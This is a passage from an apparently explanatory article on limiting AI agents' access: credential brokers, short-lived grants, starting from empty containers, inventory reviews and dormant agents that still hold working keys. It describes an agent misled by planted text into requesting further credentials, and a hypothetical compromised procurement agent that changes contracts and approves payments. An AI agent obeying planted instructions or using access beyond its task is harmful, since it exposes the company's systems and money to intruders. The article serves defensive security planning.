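The design protects better against stolen credentials than against a confused deputy. Hartman argues that somebody who compromised the agent after the first request would have one credential with less than a minute left and couldn't reach the other services. That is true if the attacker has only the credential. But an agent misled by planted text can ask the broker for the next one, and the broker might well approve because querying the database and creating tickets are part of the agent's normal work.

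OpenAI warns that after a broker stops issuing credentials, existing ones may keep working until they expire or somebody revokes them. The broker's own store also needs strong protection. Hartman cites LiteLLM, a gateway that held companies' keys for dozens of AI services. Intruders compromised it in March 2026, and the credential theft affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

### What lies behind a short-lived grant

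Short-lived grants limit how long an agent has a permission, but the effects of using it may last much longer. If the developer's agent may push code for ten minutes, a CI runner can deploy that code and leave it in production after the permission expires. An agent allowed to run the invoice workflow only once still runs it with the finance manager's rights. An agent allowed to enrol one device can leave a tagged machine on the mesh VPN for years.

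Whoever writes the template or the broker's policy therefore has to know what each grant lets an agent reach. Silverlock acknowledges that the model's guarantees cover only actions that pass through its controls, and that a remote MCP server has its own access to other systems. For example, n8n's server can start workflows that use other people's credentials. Hartman advises companies to begin by listing every credential their agents hold, whether or not the companies are ready for a broker.

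Granting access for each task makes one part of the inventory easier to maintain, because a company can keep a shared record of what agents can reach through each tool and use it when writing templates. If 50 agents all use the same 12 tools, the company needs 12 investigations instead of the 600 it would need if it started afresh for every agent. The reduction is smaller if agents use the tools through different accounts, because the same tool can then give them access to different things. The company still has to work out what each combination of tools makes possible, but software can do that quickly once the records exist.

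### Cleaning up a machine or starting with an empty one

The company can remove excess access from the developer's laptop, or it can start with an empty container or virtual machine and add tools as the task requires. Omissions are easier to notice with the second approach. A missing package stops the test from running, so the developer finds out and adds it, whereas probably nobody notices a cloud key left on the laptop within the agent's reach.

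There is less to trace when an agent runs in a new container than on a laptop, which may hold years of saved connections and forgotten keys. The container might hold a copy of one repository, the software needed to run its tests and a token limited to that repository. The company still has to trace what the token can reach through continuous integration (CI), because that doesn't depend on where the agent runs.

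The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, increasing their access and autonomy as experience grows. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that running agents under people's own accounts carries risks and that local agents make it harder to keep a central record. NIST suggests running local agents in a protected setup, such as a tightly controlled container. It accepts that many developers prefer to work locally and that local agents will remain common.

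Some tasks can't start from an empty machine. An agent that operates the old stock program needs a computer where somebody has already installed it and signed in. The company could give the agent a separate account there, close other people's sessions and turn off device sharing. The company would still have to check that machine more thoroughly than a new container, because earlier use may have left other access in place.

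When the container starts empty, every missing tool interrupts the work. If the agent asks for each addition separately, the developer may begin approving requests without reading them. NIST compares this to people who receive so many sign-in prompts that they eventually approve a malicious one. OpenAI warns that inconvenient controls can push users towards tools with less oversight. If the developer gives up on the container and runs the agent under her own account, the agent regains access to everything the company removed, and the inventory is out of date because it still lists the container.

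The agencies, NIST, and OpenAI give no figures for how long an inventory takes or how much harm it prevents. A company with many agents may have to trace the most dangerous access first. OpenAI suggests ranking agents by what they can affect, which actions they can complete without another decision, and how hard the effects are to reverse. By that standard, an agent with a deployment key would come before one that can only read a public repository. For ordinary coding work, setting up a standard container with one narrow token probably takes less work than a full inventory of every developer's laptop, and it leaves fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

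### When to repeat the inventory

OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions are checked only at deployment. Other agents come to trust it. An intruder later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and the agent's broad access lets the intruder change contracts and approve payments.

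Reviewing an agent only when the agent itself changes would miss changes elsewhere, such as a new production key on the CI runner. OpenAI's list of triggers doesn't clearly cover such changes, so the owners in the table need to report them to whoever keeps the inventory.

A regular review can catch unreported changes. CISA's general security goals include re-evaluating privileges on a recurring basis. For agents with standing credentials, a quarterly review seems a reasonable minimum. In Silverlock's model, software also uses activity logs to propose template changes, which a person must approve before they apply to future tasks.

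Agents that no longer run need reviewing too. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October report by Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in 180 days, but their credentials and connections still worked. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unverified request from outside the organisation.

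The sample comes from customers of Arrakis, a security company with a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem, and may not represent companies in general. The 60-day figure also includes agents that are still in use, since an agent that runs every 90 days would count as dormant for about a month each quarter. The 180-day figure is better evidence of abandonment, though it could still include an agent that prepares annual accounts.

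Of the agents examined, 19% had keys or tokens in their configurations that never expired. Some agents also had connections to services outside their listed integrations, so a company that compiled its inventory only from the official list would have missed them.

Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, blames the lack of an owner: "When an agent stops being used, nobody removes anything". Recording an owner and an end date at the start makes someone responsible for shutting the agent down. Stopping an agent doesn't revoke its access, so the owner also has to revoke its credentials, cancel its scheduled jobs and delete any machines it enrolled.
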